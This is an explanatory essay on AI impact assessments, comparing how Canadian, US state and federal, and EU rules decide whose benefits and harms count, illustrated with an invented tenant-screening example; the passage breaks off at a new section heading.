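# Whose interests count in AI impact assessments

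## What an AI impact assessment is and what it weighs

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of the effects that an AI system is likely to have on people. An organisation writes it before putting the system to use and updates it later. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job, parole or a payment, and many laws and government policies now require an assessment first. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued guidance in May 2025. The final draft of ISO's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) defines the assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) gives the usual definition of an impact, which is the difference between what would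 happen with an action and what would happen without it.

An AI impact assessment examines a particular use of a system, not the software in general. *Impact Assessment Card*, a 2025 paper on how to present these assessments to readers, makes this point about the EU's AI Act and breaks a use into five parts: its purpose, the organisation that runs it, the people subject to it, the technical capability involved and the sector. A face-matching model would therefore need one assessment for unlocking a phone and another for picking suspects out of a crowd.

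The assessor, who fills in the document, usually works for the deployer, the firm or public body that uses the system. The developer, who built it, is often a different company. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The guidance to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (AIA) advises them to use a mixed team and bring in their own lawyers, privacy officers and diversity specialists. In older kinds of assessment, the organisation often hires a consultant instead. ISO's draft lists staff from research, marketing, sales, security and legal departments, along with labour representatives, as possible contributors. It doesn't name affected people, meaning those the system helps make decisions about or whose data it uses. They could contribute only as "other relevant interested parties", the list's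 closing phrase, although the finished document has a heading for those directly affected.

IAIA's *Impact Assessment* places the study at the point where the organisation can still modify or abandon a proposal. This is hard to time, because the assessor has to wait until the important features of the system are settled but start while people are still willing to change them. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, then review it on a schedule. ISO's draft recommends a new assessment when the intended use, the data, the system's performance or the law changes.

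Impact assessments have different readers. A US federal appeals court said the environmental statement appeared to have two purposes, to help the agency make its own decision and to inform other agencies and the public. Canadian departments must also publish the final results of their assessments online. European firms do not have to publish the assessments that data protection law requires, so the main readers are the firm itself and, where the risk is high enough, a regulator.

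Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act took effect on 1 January 1970 and was the first federal statute to use an "impact statement", according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist, had urged Congress to include some mechanism that would force agencies to act on the law's aims. The Act required the responsible official to describe in writing a major project's environmental effects, its unavoidable harms and the alternatives. Most countries now have something similar. Clarke (2009) traces privacy impact assessment to the environmental statement, to the "technology assessment" that an office of the US Congress carried out from 1972 to 1995, and to cost-benefit analysis. Privacy commissioners in Canada and New Zealand did much to establish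 the method in the 1990s, and EU law later made a version of it, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), compulsory for high-risk uses of personal data. Companies had also begun to commission human rights assessments of their mines and supply chains. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) argues that the EU's newest form of assessment builds on both the privacy and the human rights traditions. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a model for software that public agencies use to make decisions. It drew on all of these earlier forms and added public notice, a comment period and access for outside researchers.

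### Four questions in one form

A completed assessment tends to end in a single result, such as a score, a risk level or a signature. That result depends on the answers to four separate questions, and an assessor filling in a form with one box for "benefits and risks" can answer all four without noticing.

One choice in an impact assessment is whose gains and losses to list. Having standing, as the term is used here, means having one's gains and losses counted, and an effect left off the list gets no weight in practice. The Canadian questionnaire has a place for positive impacts on clients and on the department itself, and its section on harm covers rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the ecosystem. But assessors often write down a measurement that stands in for the harm. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of five older kinds of impact assessment by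 the US research institute Data & Society, gives the example of a hiring algorithm. The assessor might record that its error rates differ between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly fails to get the job. An assessor who lists only errors will also miss harms from systems that work exactly as specified, such as facial recognition that discourages people from attending a protest.

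The assessor also has to choose a baseline to compare the system with. Data & Society describes a 2014 application by Anadarko, an oil and gas company, to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of Wyoming. The company's consultants compared the plan with a smaller, less damaging set of wells and with no construction at all, allowing for the erosion and other human activity that would have continued anyway. For an AI system, the obvious baseline is the existing manual process, which has errors of its own. Suppose clerks wrongly reject one claimant in ten and a new system wrongly rejects one in twelve. The system is an improvement on the clerks, but it is worse than a better-tested version of the same software that wrongly rejects one in twenty.

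Aggregation means adding up the gains and losses that fall on different people to reach one verdict. A nearly pure example is the fiscal impact assessment that Menlo Park, California, commissioned in 2016, when its council had to decide on a large mixed-use development. The consultants looked at the city's past finances and at similar cities that had approved similar projects, then estimated costs and revenues with and without the development. They reduced schools, street safety and the kinds of jobs on offer to one figure, the effect on the city's budget, so that the council could weigh the gains against the losses. That figure could not reflect a resident's concerns about crowded classrooms beyond their cost to the city.

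In the Canadian score, answers about risk can add up to 169 points. Answers about safeguards are tallied separately, up to 77 points, and a department that reaches 80 per cent of that maximum deducts 15 per cent from its risk points. The remaining risk points, as a percentage of 169, place the system in one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. A project with 90 risk points would score 53 per cent, in Level III. If its safeguards qualified for the deduction, it would fall to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, in Level II. Departments also record the benefits they expect, but only safeguards reduce the score. An official who does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so missing information about risks makes a project look safer.

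An impact assessment does not, by definition, require any particular way of combining the considerations it weighs. Clarke notes that even cost-benefit analysis ranges from a narrow financial calculation to one that includes the perspectives of people other than the project's sponsor. Mantelero similarly notes that assessments dealing with rights can differ in how much importance they give those rights, whether they allow a project to compromise them, and whether they weigh the risks against the benefits of innovation.

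Writing an impact assessment is separate from deciding whether to proceed, and often constrains that decision very little. The US Supreme Court held in 1980 that the environmental statute does not oblige an agency to favour the environment, so an agency may describe the damage in full and still build. The level assigned by the Canadian score determines which safeguards a department must adopt, not whether to proceed. Clarke quotes a US commission that reviewed federal privacy law in 1977 and concluded that the law provided no way to ask whether a given record-keeping system should exist at all.

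Data & Society uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In Wyoming the gas company was the actor and the federal Bureau of Land Management was the forum, which could refuse a permit. In Menlo Park the council made the decision, and the residents' only remedy was the next election. A company that commissions a study of its own human rights record is generally both actor and forum, because it chooses which findings to address. Data & Society found that many proposals for assessing algorithms also give one party both roles. This affects how benefits are weighed, because the party that decides also stands to gain.

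### The letting example

An invented case will make the disagreements easier to follow. A letting company uses an AI system to screen the 10,000 people who apply for its flats each year. Its staff used to screen them by hand, and the gains and losses below are measured against that. The company saves $500,000 a year, and each applicant gets a faster answer, which is worth $30 to them. But the system wrongly refuses 50 more people than the staff did, and each of them loses $8,000. Forty of the 50 belong to a protected group, meaning one defined by a characteristic, such as race or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. This group makes up 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants.

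In a second version of the case, the company adds safeguards that cost nothing and halve the extra errors to 25, of which 20 fall on the protected group. Everything else stays the same.

| Yearly effect, compared with manual screening | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company's saving | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Faster answers (10,000 applicants at $30) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
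| Extra wrongful refusals (at $8,000 each) | 50 people, $400,000 | 25 people, $200,000 |
| Share of these losses on the protected group (2,000 applicants) | 40 people, $320,000 | 20 people, $160,000 |
| Share on all other applicants (8,000) | 10 people, $80,000 | 5 people, $40,000 |

Without safeguards, the extra risk of a wrongful refusal is 2 per cent for a member of the protected group and 0.125 per cent for anyone else, a ratio of sixteen to one. The safeguards halve both rates, so the ratio stays the same. The fifty applicants wrongly refused are in addition to those the staff used to refuse by mistake, whose number the example does not give. To keep the arithmetic short, the example also leaves out landlords and the people who end up renting the flats that the fifty should have had. An assessor in a real company would have to decide whether to include them.

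The dollar values in the example are disputed. They are stipulated, not estimated, and one may doubt that any estimate could serve the same purpose. Someone wrongly refused a flat may pay a higher rent elsewhere, which can be counted in dollars. They may also learn that a company judged them a bad risk because of a trait they share with other people, and no market sets a price for that. Impact assessment has had this difficulty from the start. The provision now in section 4332 of the U.S. Code (2015) directs federal agencies to find ways of giving "presently unquantified" environmental values appropriate consideration along with economic and technical ones, and the word "presently" leaves it unclear whether Congress expected these values to be quantified eventually. The example uses dollars because one of the main positions cannot be stated clearly without them, and its opponents can then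 say exactly what they think the figures leave out.

People who accept every fact in the table may still disagree about what the company should do, and most of the disagreement is among three views. On the first, every gain and loss counts, including the company's saving, and the company may use the system if the gains are larger than the losses. On the second, the applicants' rights limit what the company may do to them, however large the savings or the convenience to everyone else. On the third, the company owes each affected person, including each of the fifty, a reason they could be expected to accept and a say in the decision.

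## Whose benefits and whose harms the laws tell assessors to consider

None of the main impact assessment laws adopts one of these three views by name, but their lists of what an assessor must cover often determine whose gains and losses can affect the result. Under privacy laws in several American states, a firm weighs benefits to everyone, itself included, against risks to the people whose data it uses. EU lawmakers concentrated on risks and barely mentioned benefits. The US government had its own agencies compare benefits with risks until 2025, when it changed the test.

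Whose interests an assessor counts can decide a case. In the letting example without safeguards, applicants gain $300,000 from faster answers and lose $400,000 through wrongful refusals, so the system does more harm than good if the assessor counts only applicants. If the assessor also counts the company's $500,000 saving, the benefits total $800,000, twice the losses. With safeguards, applicants gain $300,000 and lose $200,000, so the benefits exceed the losses whether or not the assessor counts the company's saving.

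| Law or policy | Whose benefits | Whose harms | Baseline | If the risks are greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's privacy act | The firm, the consumer, other stakeholders, the public | The consumer | None named | No rule |
| Colorado's privacy act and rules | The same four | The consumer | None named | The firm cannot complete a valid assessment |
| California's privacy rules | The same four | The consumer | None named | A "goal" of restricting or prohibiting the use |
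| US federal memo of 2024 (withdrawn) | Mainly the agency and the people it serves | Those most affected, including underserved communities | Alternative strategies, in some cases | The agency should not use the AI |
| US federal memo of 2025 | Mainly the agency and the people it serves | The public | Existing agency processes | No comparison required, but the agency must stop if it cannot properly reduce the risks |
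| EU data protection law, Article 35 | None listed, only the purposes of the processing | People whose data the firm uses, and others concerned | Less intrusive ways to the same purpose | The firm consults the regulator if a high risk remains |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (developers) | None listed | Anyone whose health, safety or rights the system may harm | None named | The developer reduces the risk to an acceptable level |
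| EU AI Act, Article 27 (certain deployers) | None listed | People and groups likely to be affected | None named | No rule on whether to proceed |

### Four beneficiaries and one bearer of risk

In November 2020 California voters approved Proposition 24, which amended the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The measure created the California Privacy Protection Agency and instructed it to write rules on risk assessments. Under that instruction, reprinted in the agency's *Revised Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), a business must weigh the benefits to "the business, the consumer, other stakeholders, and the public" against only the risks to the consumer's rights.

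Virginia's legislature passed its Consumer Data Protection Act in March 2021, and Colorado enacted the Colorado Privacy Act that July. Both acts require a firm to weigh the benefits to itself, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public against the risks to the consumer. Virginia's act also requires the firm to consider what consumers reasonably expect, the context of the data processing and the firm's relationship with them.

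The laws let assessors count benefits to anyone, because "other stakeholders" and "the public" leave nobody out, but they let assessors count risks only to the consumer. Suppose a letting company's system works quickly, so a landlord fills a flat sooner, but it wrongly refuses an applicant who has a child. The assessor can count the landlord's gain, because the landlord is a stakeholder. The child loses a home too, but the assessor has no obvious place to record that loss unless the company also holds data about the child. The Virginia and Colorado acts widen the gap slightly, since they expressly include indirect benefits and have no matching phrase for harms.

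These laws may leave out harms to third parties because they are privacy statutes. Their drafters presumably meant to protect the people whose data a firm handles, and someone the firm harms in another way may have a remedy under another law. But that would be a reason to leave third parties out altogether, and it doesn't explain why the laws count benefits to them.

The word "consumer" further limits whose harms count in some states. In Virginia and Colorado it excludes people acting in an employment context, so harms to a job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects don't count in the comparison. California's definition covers any resident. *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, reproduces the California agency's example of a business that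 records job interviews and lets emotion-recognition software choose whom to hire. That business must assess the risks to its applicants. People applying for flats act as private individuals and count as consumers in all three states.

California's statute is also inconsistent about which harms matter. It refers first to risks to the consumer's "rights" and then to risks to the consumer's "privacy". The agency's rules use "privacy", which looks like the narrower word, but they give it a wide meaning. Their examples of negative impacts include data breaches, loss of control over one's information, coercion, discrimination, and physical, economic, reputational and psychological harm. A wrongful refusal of a flat would count as an economic harm. The discrimination heading covers only unlawful discrimination, so the assessor could list the protected group's 40 refusals there only if the pattern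 broke the law. Otherwise, each refusal would still count as an economic loss, but nothing would be added for the sixteen-to-one difference in risk.

All three states have the firm consider the risks that remain after safeguards, but they differ on which safeguards count. Virginia's act refers to safeguards that the firm "can" employ. Read literally, this would allow the letting company to enter the $200,000 loss from the second version of the example while still running the first. Colorado's regulators closed that gap with Rule 8.02, reproduced by ANA, a trade association of American advertisers, under which only safeguards "in place" reduce the risks.

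Rule 8.02 also requires the firm to prove more than the statutes do. The assessment must be a "genuine, thoughtful analysis" that demonstrates that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks, whereas the condition in California's statute applies if the risks outweigh the benefits. These tests can give different results when the figures are uncertain. In the letting example without safeguards, the benefits are $800,000, which equals the losses if each of the 50 wrongful refusals costs $16,000. If the assessor can establish only that each refusal costs between $8,000 and $20,000, total losses lie between $400,000 and $1 million. The assessor cannot demonstrate that the benefits are greater, so the assessment fails in Colorado. Nor can the assessor establish that the risks are greater, so California's condition does not apply. Rule 8.02 therefore puts a firm at a disadvantage when it lacks information,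 whereas a Canadian department that lacks information receives a lower score.

Colorado's second law on the subject, its 2024 AI Act, would have required deployers of "high-risk" systems to write impact assessments. Deployers would have stated a system's purpose and benefits and analysed any foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, without having to weigh the benefits against the risks. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original act took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers a narrower class, automated technology that firms use to make "consequential decisions", and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

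The new act also drops the impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), from another law firm, traces the change to mounting concern about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan legislative committee whose recommendations became the new act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a third law firm, companies must instead notify people when they use technology the act covers and explain adverse outcomes, such as a refused application. People may ask them to correct inaccurate data and, for some decisions, to have a human reconsider. The earlier comparison of benefits and risks survives only in the separate privacy act, for companies large enough to fall under it.

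### How California's ban became a goal

Under the final part of the California instruction, businesses are to submit assessments with "the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing" if the risks to the consumer's privacy outweigh the benefits to all four parties. This could mean that the agency must forbid any processing that fails the comparison, or only that businesses should make the comparison with that possibility in mind. The agency started with the first reading and ended up close to the second.

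In December 2023, the California Privacy Protection Agency published a draft for its board under which a business "shall not" process personal information for a listed high-risk activity if the risks outweighed the benefits. The formal proposal of November 2024, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), kept the ban in a section 7154 titled "Prohibition Against Processing If Risks to Consumers' Privacy Outweigh Benefits". In May 2025 the agency issued a revised text that retitled the section "Goal of a Risk Assessment" and only restated the statutory goal. According to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, the board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

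The ban was only the most visible thing to go.

| | Draft of December 2023 | Proposal of November 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| If risks outweigh benefits | The business shall not process the data | The business must not process the data | The goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing |
| Profit from the processing | State it, with an estimate if possible | State it, with an estimate if possible | Identify it |
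| Benefits and negative impacts | Describe both in the assessment | Identify and document both | Identify both, with no duty to document them |
| Reasons for the verdict | Explain how and why one side outweighs the other | No requirement | No requirement |
| Advantage over manual processing | Explain any such benefits of automation | No requirement | No requirement |
| A later fall in the benefits | Update the assessment | Update the assessment | No update until the regular review |

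The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, in which the agency justified each change, gives the background to the last column. The agency briefly explained that it changed section 7154 to clarify the goal "as stated in the CCPA" and to put the requirements and the goal in one place. It did not explain why it no longer thought a ban necessary.

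Profit still counts as a benefit, and a business that profits from the processing must identify that profit in specific terms. The 2024 proposal had told businesses to identify profit and, "when possible", to estimate it. The agency deleted that sentence as duplicative, reasoning that the general duty to identify benefits already covered money. But the duty to estimate appeared nowhere else, so the deletion removed it. The letting company would now have to identify its saving on staff, but would not have to state that it is $500,000. Without a figure, nobody can check whether the saving is large enough to offset 50 wrongful refusals.

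The change with the widest effect lets businesses leave the benefits and the negative impacts out of the written "risk assessment report". A California risk assessment has nine parts, and a business must document only the other seven. It must still identify the benefits and the negative impacts, and "improving our service" is too vague to count. The California Privacy Protection Agency said this was "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time", a phrase it used for many of the cuts.

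Francis and Gluck point out that this distinction matters because the report is what a business must hand over when the agency or the state's attorney general demands it. An official who obtains the letting company's report would learn its purpose, the data it uses, the system's logic and output, the planned safeguards, who approved the assessment and the decision to go ahead. The official might find neither the $800,000 nor the $400,000. Some harms would show indirectly, since a company describing its safeguards will often mention what they guard against. An investigator could also interview the people who supplied information, whom the report names. But an outsider could not reconstruct the comparison from the report alone.

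Companies that operate in several states may still produce a fuller record. The final rules allow a business to reuse an assessment that it wrote for another law, and the agency gives an assessment that follows Colorado's rules as an example. Since Colorado requires businesses to show that benefits outweigh risks, a firm that prepares one document for both states has to record both.

The list of harms also became shorter and less binding over the drafts. The December 2023 draft required businesses to consider nine kinds of harm "at a minimum". The first was constitutional harm, such as deterring people from political participation, religious activity or joining a union. Facial recognition that keeps people away from a protest would have counted. By November 2024 the list contained only harms that a business "may consider", and the only constitutional harm left was disclosing what people read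 or watch. The final rules dropped that too, because the agency considered it an example of people losing control over their information. The earliest draft also required businesses to explain the size and likelihood of each harm and how they had worked these out. The final rules require assessors to identify the sources and causes of negative impacts, but not the criteria they used to judge them.

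Another cut affects systems already in use. Businesses must update an assessment within 45 days of a material change. Earlier drafts counted a fall in benefits as a material change, but the final version counts only new or greater harms and weaker safeguards. Suppose the letting company's saving disappears after a year because the software supplier raises its price. Without safeguards, the benefits fall from $800,000 to $300,000, which is less than the $400,000 in harms. Because no applicant faces a greater risk, the company can wait to update the assessment until its next regular review, which may be up to three years later.

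Cost was one motive for the revisions. National Law Review (2025) reported that the agency expected the May 2025 text to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, 64 per cent of the earlier cost. That figure covers the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and rules on automated decisions. The article adds that the revisions addressed possible constitutional defects in the risk assessments. The concern was probably compelled speech. In August 2024 a federal appeals court, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, had blocked California from enforcing a different law that required online services to report on harmful content children might see, because such reports force a company to give its opinion on a contested subject. A duty to record the harms of one's own product might have faced a similar challenge, although the agency's stated reason for removing it was simplicity.

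The final rules can still be read as requiring a business to act on the result. Francis and Gluck call the comparison a "balancing test" and treat the business's decision on whether to start as depending on its outcome. The text supports them to the extent that a business must document that decision. But it no longer explicitly prohibits a business from going ahead after finding that the risks outweigh the benefits. Practice has not yet settled the question, because businesses with existing systems have until 31 December 2027 to complete their first assessments.

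### Two memos to US federal agencies

The US government sets the rules for its own use of AI through memos from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its memo M-24-10, of March 2024, required an impact assessment for AI that affected people's rights or safety. An agency had to state the expected benefit and support it with measures such as lower costs, shorter waits or less risk to human life. If it could not quantify the benefit, it had to show in words that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to document the people whom the system would affect most, the ways in which it might fail and the risks to underserved communities. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI.

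The word "meaningfully" made this comparison stricter than any in the state privacy laws, because a narrow advantage was not enough. But the sentence used "should", a weaker instruction to agencies than the "must" in other parts of the memo.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) rescinded that memo in April 2025. The new memo, M-25-21, issued by Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought, tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles. It still requires an impact assessment for "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to housing. A federal agency that used the letting company's software to decide on applications for public housing would have to complete one.

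The agency must document the intended purpose and the expected benefit, using specific metrics or qualitative analysis of costs, customer experience and other positive outcomes "as compared to existing agency processes". It must describe the data and its fitness for the purpose. It must record potential impacts on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination. It must also set a schedule for reassessment and summarise direct costs and expected savings. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs.

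This is the clearest statement of a baseline in any of the texts. In the earlier case of the claims clerks, the system counts as a benefit because it makes fewer mistakes than they do. An official need not compare it with the better-tested version of the same software. The memo also has agencies consider the impacts "of using or not using AI", so an official can count the harm that a slow or careless manual process would keep causing. That is sensible, but it also gives an agency that already wants the system another argument for it.

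The 2025 memo gives more explicit standing to the agency's interests than to the public's. It has a separate heading for costs and savings, and the savings are the agency's. It has no such heading for what a claimant loses, such as the time and money spent on an appeal. An assessor could include these losses among the system's potential impacts, but the supporting documents under that heading concern privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. If an eligible family loses its place in public housing through an ordinary mistake, without discrimination or misuse of data, the harm does not fit neatly under any of these.

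The assessment provisions no longer contain the sentence on benefits that do not outweigh risks. They require a signature from the person who accepts the risk, but no comparison of risks and benefits. In the body of the memo, Vought separately directs agencies to stop using high-impact AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". The 2024 memo had a similar duty in addition to its comparison.

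The difference is clearest for a system that does little good. Suppose an agency buys software that sorts housing applications marginally faster than staff do but causes a few extra wrongful refusals, which the agency has reduced as far as it reasonably can. An official following the 2024 memo should have rejected the software, because the benefit did not meaningfully outweigh even this small risk. Under the 2025 memo, the official can decide that the mitigation is proper and approve it. Under both memos, an agency must stop using a system with severe risks it cannot reduce, however useful the system is. This is closer to treating rights as limits than to adding all benefits and harms into one sum. How much the 2025 memo protects people depends on how officials interpret "proper", which it does not define.

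### Risks without a list of benefits in the EU

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires at least four elements in a data protection impact assessment. The assessor must describe the processing and its purposes, including any "legitimate interest" the organisation pursues, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures to address those risks.

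The assessment has no separate element for benefits, so an assessor considers them through the purposes of the processing. The letting company could give faster and cheaper screening as its purpose, and its $500,000 saving would help explain why it wants the system. The assessor would then ask whether the company needs this processing to achieve that purpose and whether the effect on applicants is excessive. A benefit outside the purpose, such as a general gain to the local economy, has no obvious role. To judge necessity, the assessor must also ask whether the company could achieve the same purpose with less data or a less intrusive method. The system is therefore compared with the least intrusive workable alternative, not with the old manual process. California's rules partly reflect this idea by requiring a business to document the minimum personal information it needs for its purpose.

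Article 35 covers a wider range of harms than the American state laws do. The third element concerns the people whose data the organisation processes. The fourth covers the rights and legitimate interests of those people and of "other persons concerned", who could include the refused applicant's child, for whom the state laws have no obvious place. Third parties therefore appear in the American comparison as people who may benefit, whereas in the European one the organisation must protect them. The regulation's recitals, which explain its provisions, list discrimination, financial loss, damage to reputation and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage" among the possible harms. If a high risk remains after the planned measures, the organisation has to consult its regulator before it begins.

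The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides the work between the developer and the deployer. Article 9 obliges the developer of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must consider whether the system may harm children or other vulnerable groups. It must remove or reduce these risks as far as is technically feasible, until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable.

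Article 9 does not mention benefits or define "acceptable". By contrast, the EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires manufacturers to show that risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Developers may be unable to judge a risk acceptable without considering what people get in return, since hardly anyone accepts a risk for nothing. If so, benefits affect the judgement under Article 9 without being recorded, and nobody has specified whose benefits they are. The duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible partly limits the influence of benefits. A developer who could cheaply halve the wrongful refusals must do so, even if the system's benefits already exceed its harms.

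Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The duty applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private letting company would probably be covered only if its screening system scored applicants' creditworthiness. A housing association might count as a provider of public services.

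Article 27, as the EU adopted it in 2024, has six parts:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- the period and frequency of use
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain

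The list includes no benefits to the deployer, the public or the affected people. The 10,000 applicants who get a faster answer are listed among those affected, but the deployer has nowhere to record that the system helps them, whereas a Canadian department does.

The omission could be read as a decision that benefits cannot justify harm to fundamental rights, which would place Article 27 near the second of the three views. A more modest explanation is that lawmakers had already considered the usefulness of these systems when they chose to regulate credit scoring and similar uses rather than prohibit them, and that the GDPR already requires deployers that handle personal data to examine their purposes. Where a data protection assessment already covers part of what Article 27 requires, the Article 27 assessment complements it. On this explanation, the missing benefits appear in the data protection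 assessment, but only as purposes, and neither assessment requires the deployer to add them up.

Article 27 also has no rule for a deployer that finds serious risks, though an earlier version did. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no fundamental rights assessment, and the European Parliament added one in June 2023 for almost all deployers of high-risk systems. Parliament's version would have required a detailed plan to reduce the harms. A deployer that could not produce one would have had to refrain from using the system and tell the developer and the national regulator. The negotiators of the final act dropped this requirement and kept the assessment for a smaller group of deployers. They also replaced the plan to reduce harm with a description of what the deployer will do once harm occurs. California's drafters likewise removed a duty not to proceed after a bad result.

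Deployers do not have to comply with Article 27 yet, though guides written before summer 2026 still give its original starting date of 2 August 2026. Goodwin mentions the political agreement of May 2026 to delay parts of the act, and the resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. A National Law Review article of that month, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2028 date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 27 concerns uses that the AI Act lists itself, such as credit scoring, so the 2027 date applies. Until then, a European company that screens tenants has to complete only the data protection assessment, if its use of personal data is risky enough to require one.

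## The view that every benefit counts, including the firm's

On the first of the three views, an assessor counts every gain and every loss, whoever it falls on, and approves the system if the gains are larger. The American privacy statutes, which let firms count benefits to anyone, come closest to this view. Economists call the method cost-benefit analysis. *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler and Posner 1999) defends it as a reasonable way to raise overall welfare, as long as people's preferences are undistorted or an analyst can reconstruct what they would be without the distortion. US agencies have used it since 1936, when Congress ordered them to weigh the costs and benefits of flood-control projects, and Adler and Posner credit executive orders of the Reagan and Clinton administrations with making it routine.

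In the letting example without safeguards, the sum is a gain of $400,000, so the company may go ahead. If the assessor leaves out the company's $500,000 saving, the sum is a loss of $100,000. Defenders of this view therefore have to show that the saving belongs in the sum.

### The case for leaving nobody out

Refusing a useful system also harms people. If the company keeps screening by hand, 10,000 applicants a year wait longer for an answer, and few of them will ever know they could have had it sooner. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defended cost-benefit analysis as a way to correct for harms that people overlook. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and a family turned away by a computer is easier to recall than a few days' delay for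 thousands of people. An assessor who writes down the size of both harms is less likely to overlook the delay.

Suppose instead that the company already used the system and a regulator proposed to switch it off. That would spare 50 people a loss of $8,000 each, but it would cost the company $500,000 and every applicant $30. Someone who would forbid the company to introduce the system but would let it keep one already in use is favouring the status quo.

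Businesses made this argument to California's regulators while the state's rules were in draft. CalChamber (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce, cited its consultants' estimate that policies which stifled even a small fraction of the use of automated decision technology would have effects "ranging into the tens of billions per year". It added that consumers would also lose, because they would receive fewer offers they wanted. The estimate suggests how much may depend on automation, but it does not show that risk assessments would slow adoption, and an analyst would still have to subtract the harms that slower adoption prevents. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) warned that if the rules covered every system that played any part in a decision, some organisations might avoid useful software. Others might remove the human reviewer, since the rules would treat the decision as automated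 either way.

A second argument is that a firm's saving must end up with somebody, because a company cannot be better or worse off in the way a person can. Competition may force the letting company to charge landlords less, and landlords may pass some of that on in lower rent. The rest may go to staff in higher pay or to owners, some of whom are saving for a pension. Dobes makes the same point about places in *Defining Regional "Standing" for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, noting that benefits go to populations and not to an abstract entity such as a region. Excluding the company's saving therefore excludes gains to people, some of whom may be applicants.

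An assessment that leaves out a group's benefits must also leave out its costs, which can have odd results. Legal Planet's *Whose interests count and how much* (2022) discusses the first Trump administration's decision to count only the climate damage that occurs inside the United States. An analyst who applied that rule consistently would also have to ignore the costs of regulation that fall on foreign investors and customers. Likewise, if the letting company's saving doesn't count, neither does its spending on safeguards. A safeguard that cost the company $5 million and prevented a single wrongful refusal would then appear to be a gain of $8,000.

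The method also makes assessors show their reasoning, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen treats as its first principle in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000). He argues that the public may legitimately ask why an official chose one project over another, and that explicit values make it harder to push through decisions people would reject if they saw the reasons. He concedes Sunstein's point that people often agree on a decision while disagreeing about the reasons for it, and that their agreement may not survive a full statement of those reasons. For a private firm, the advantage holds only if someone outside can see the figures, and California no longer requires businesses to estimate their profit.

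Industry did not apply the view consistently. CalChamber objected to a draft provision that would have had businesses consider economic harms such as higher prices and lower wages, because these lay outside a privacy regulator's mandate. But if everything counts, a consumer's lost wages matter as much as a firm's extra profit. CalChamber also objected to the proposed ban on processing whose risks outweighed its benefits. If the harms exceed all the benefits, including the firm's profit, the processing leaves people worse off overall. Someone who holds this view could still oppose the ban because firms' estimates are rough and a mistaken ban is harmful, but that is an objection only to using a ban to enforce the weighing.

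### Winners who could pay the losers

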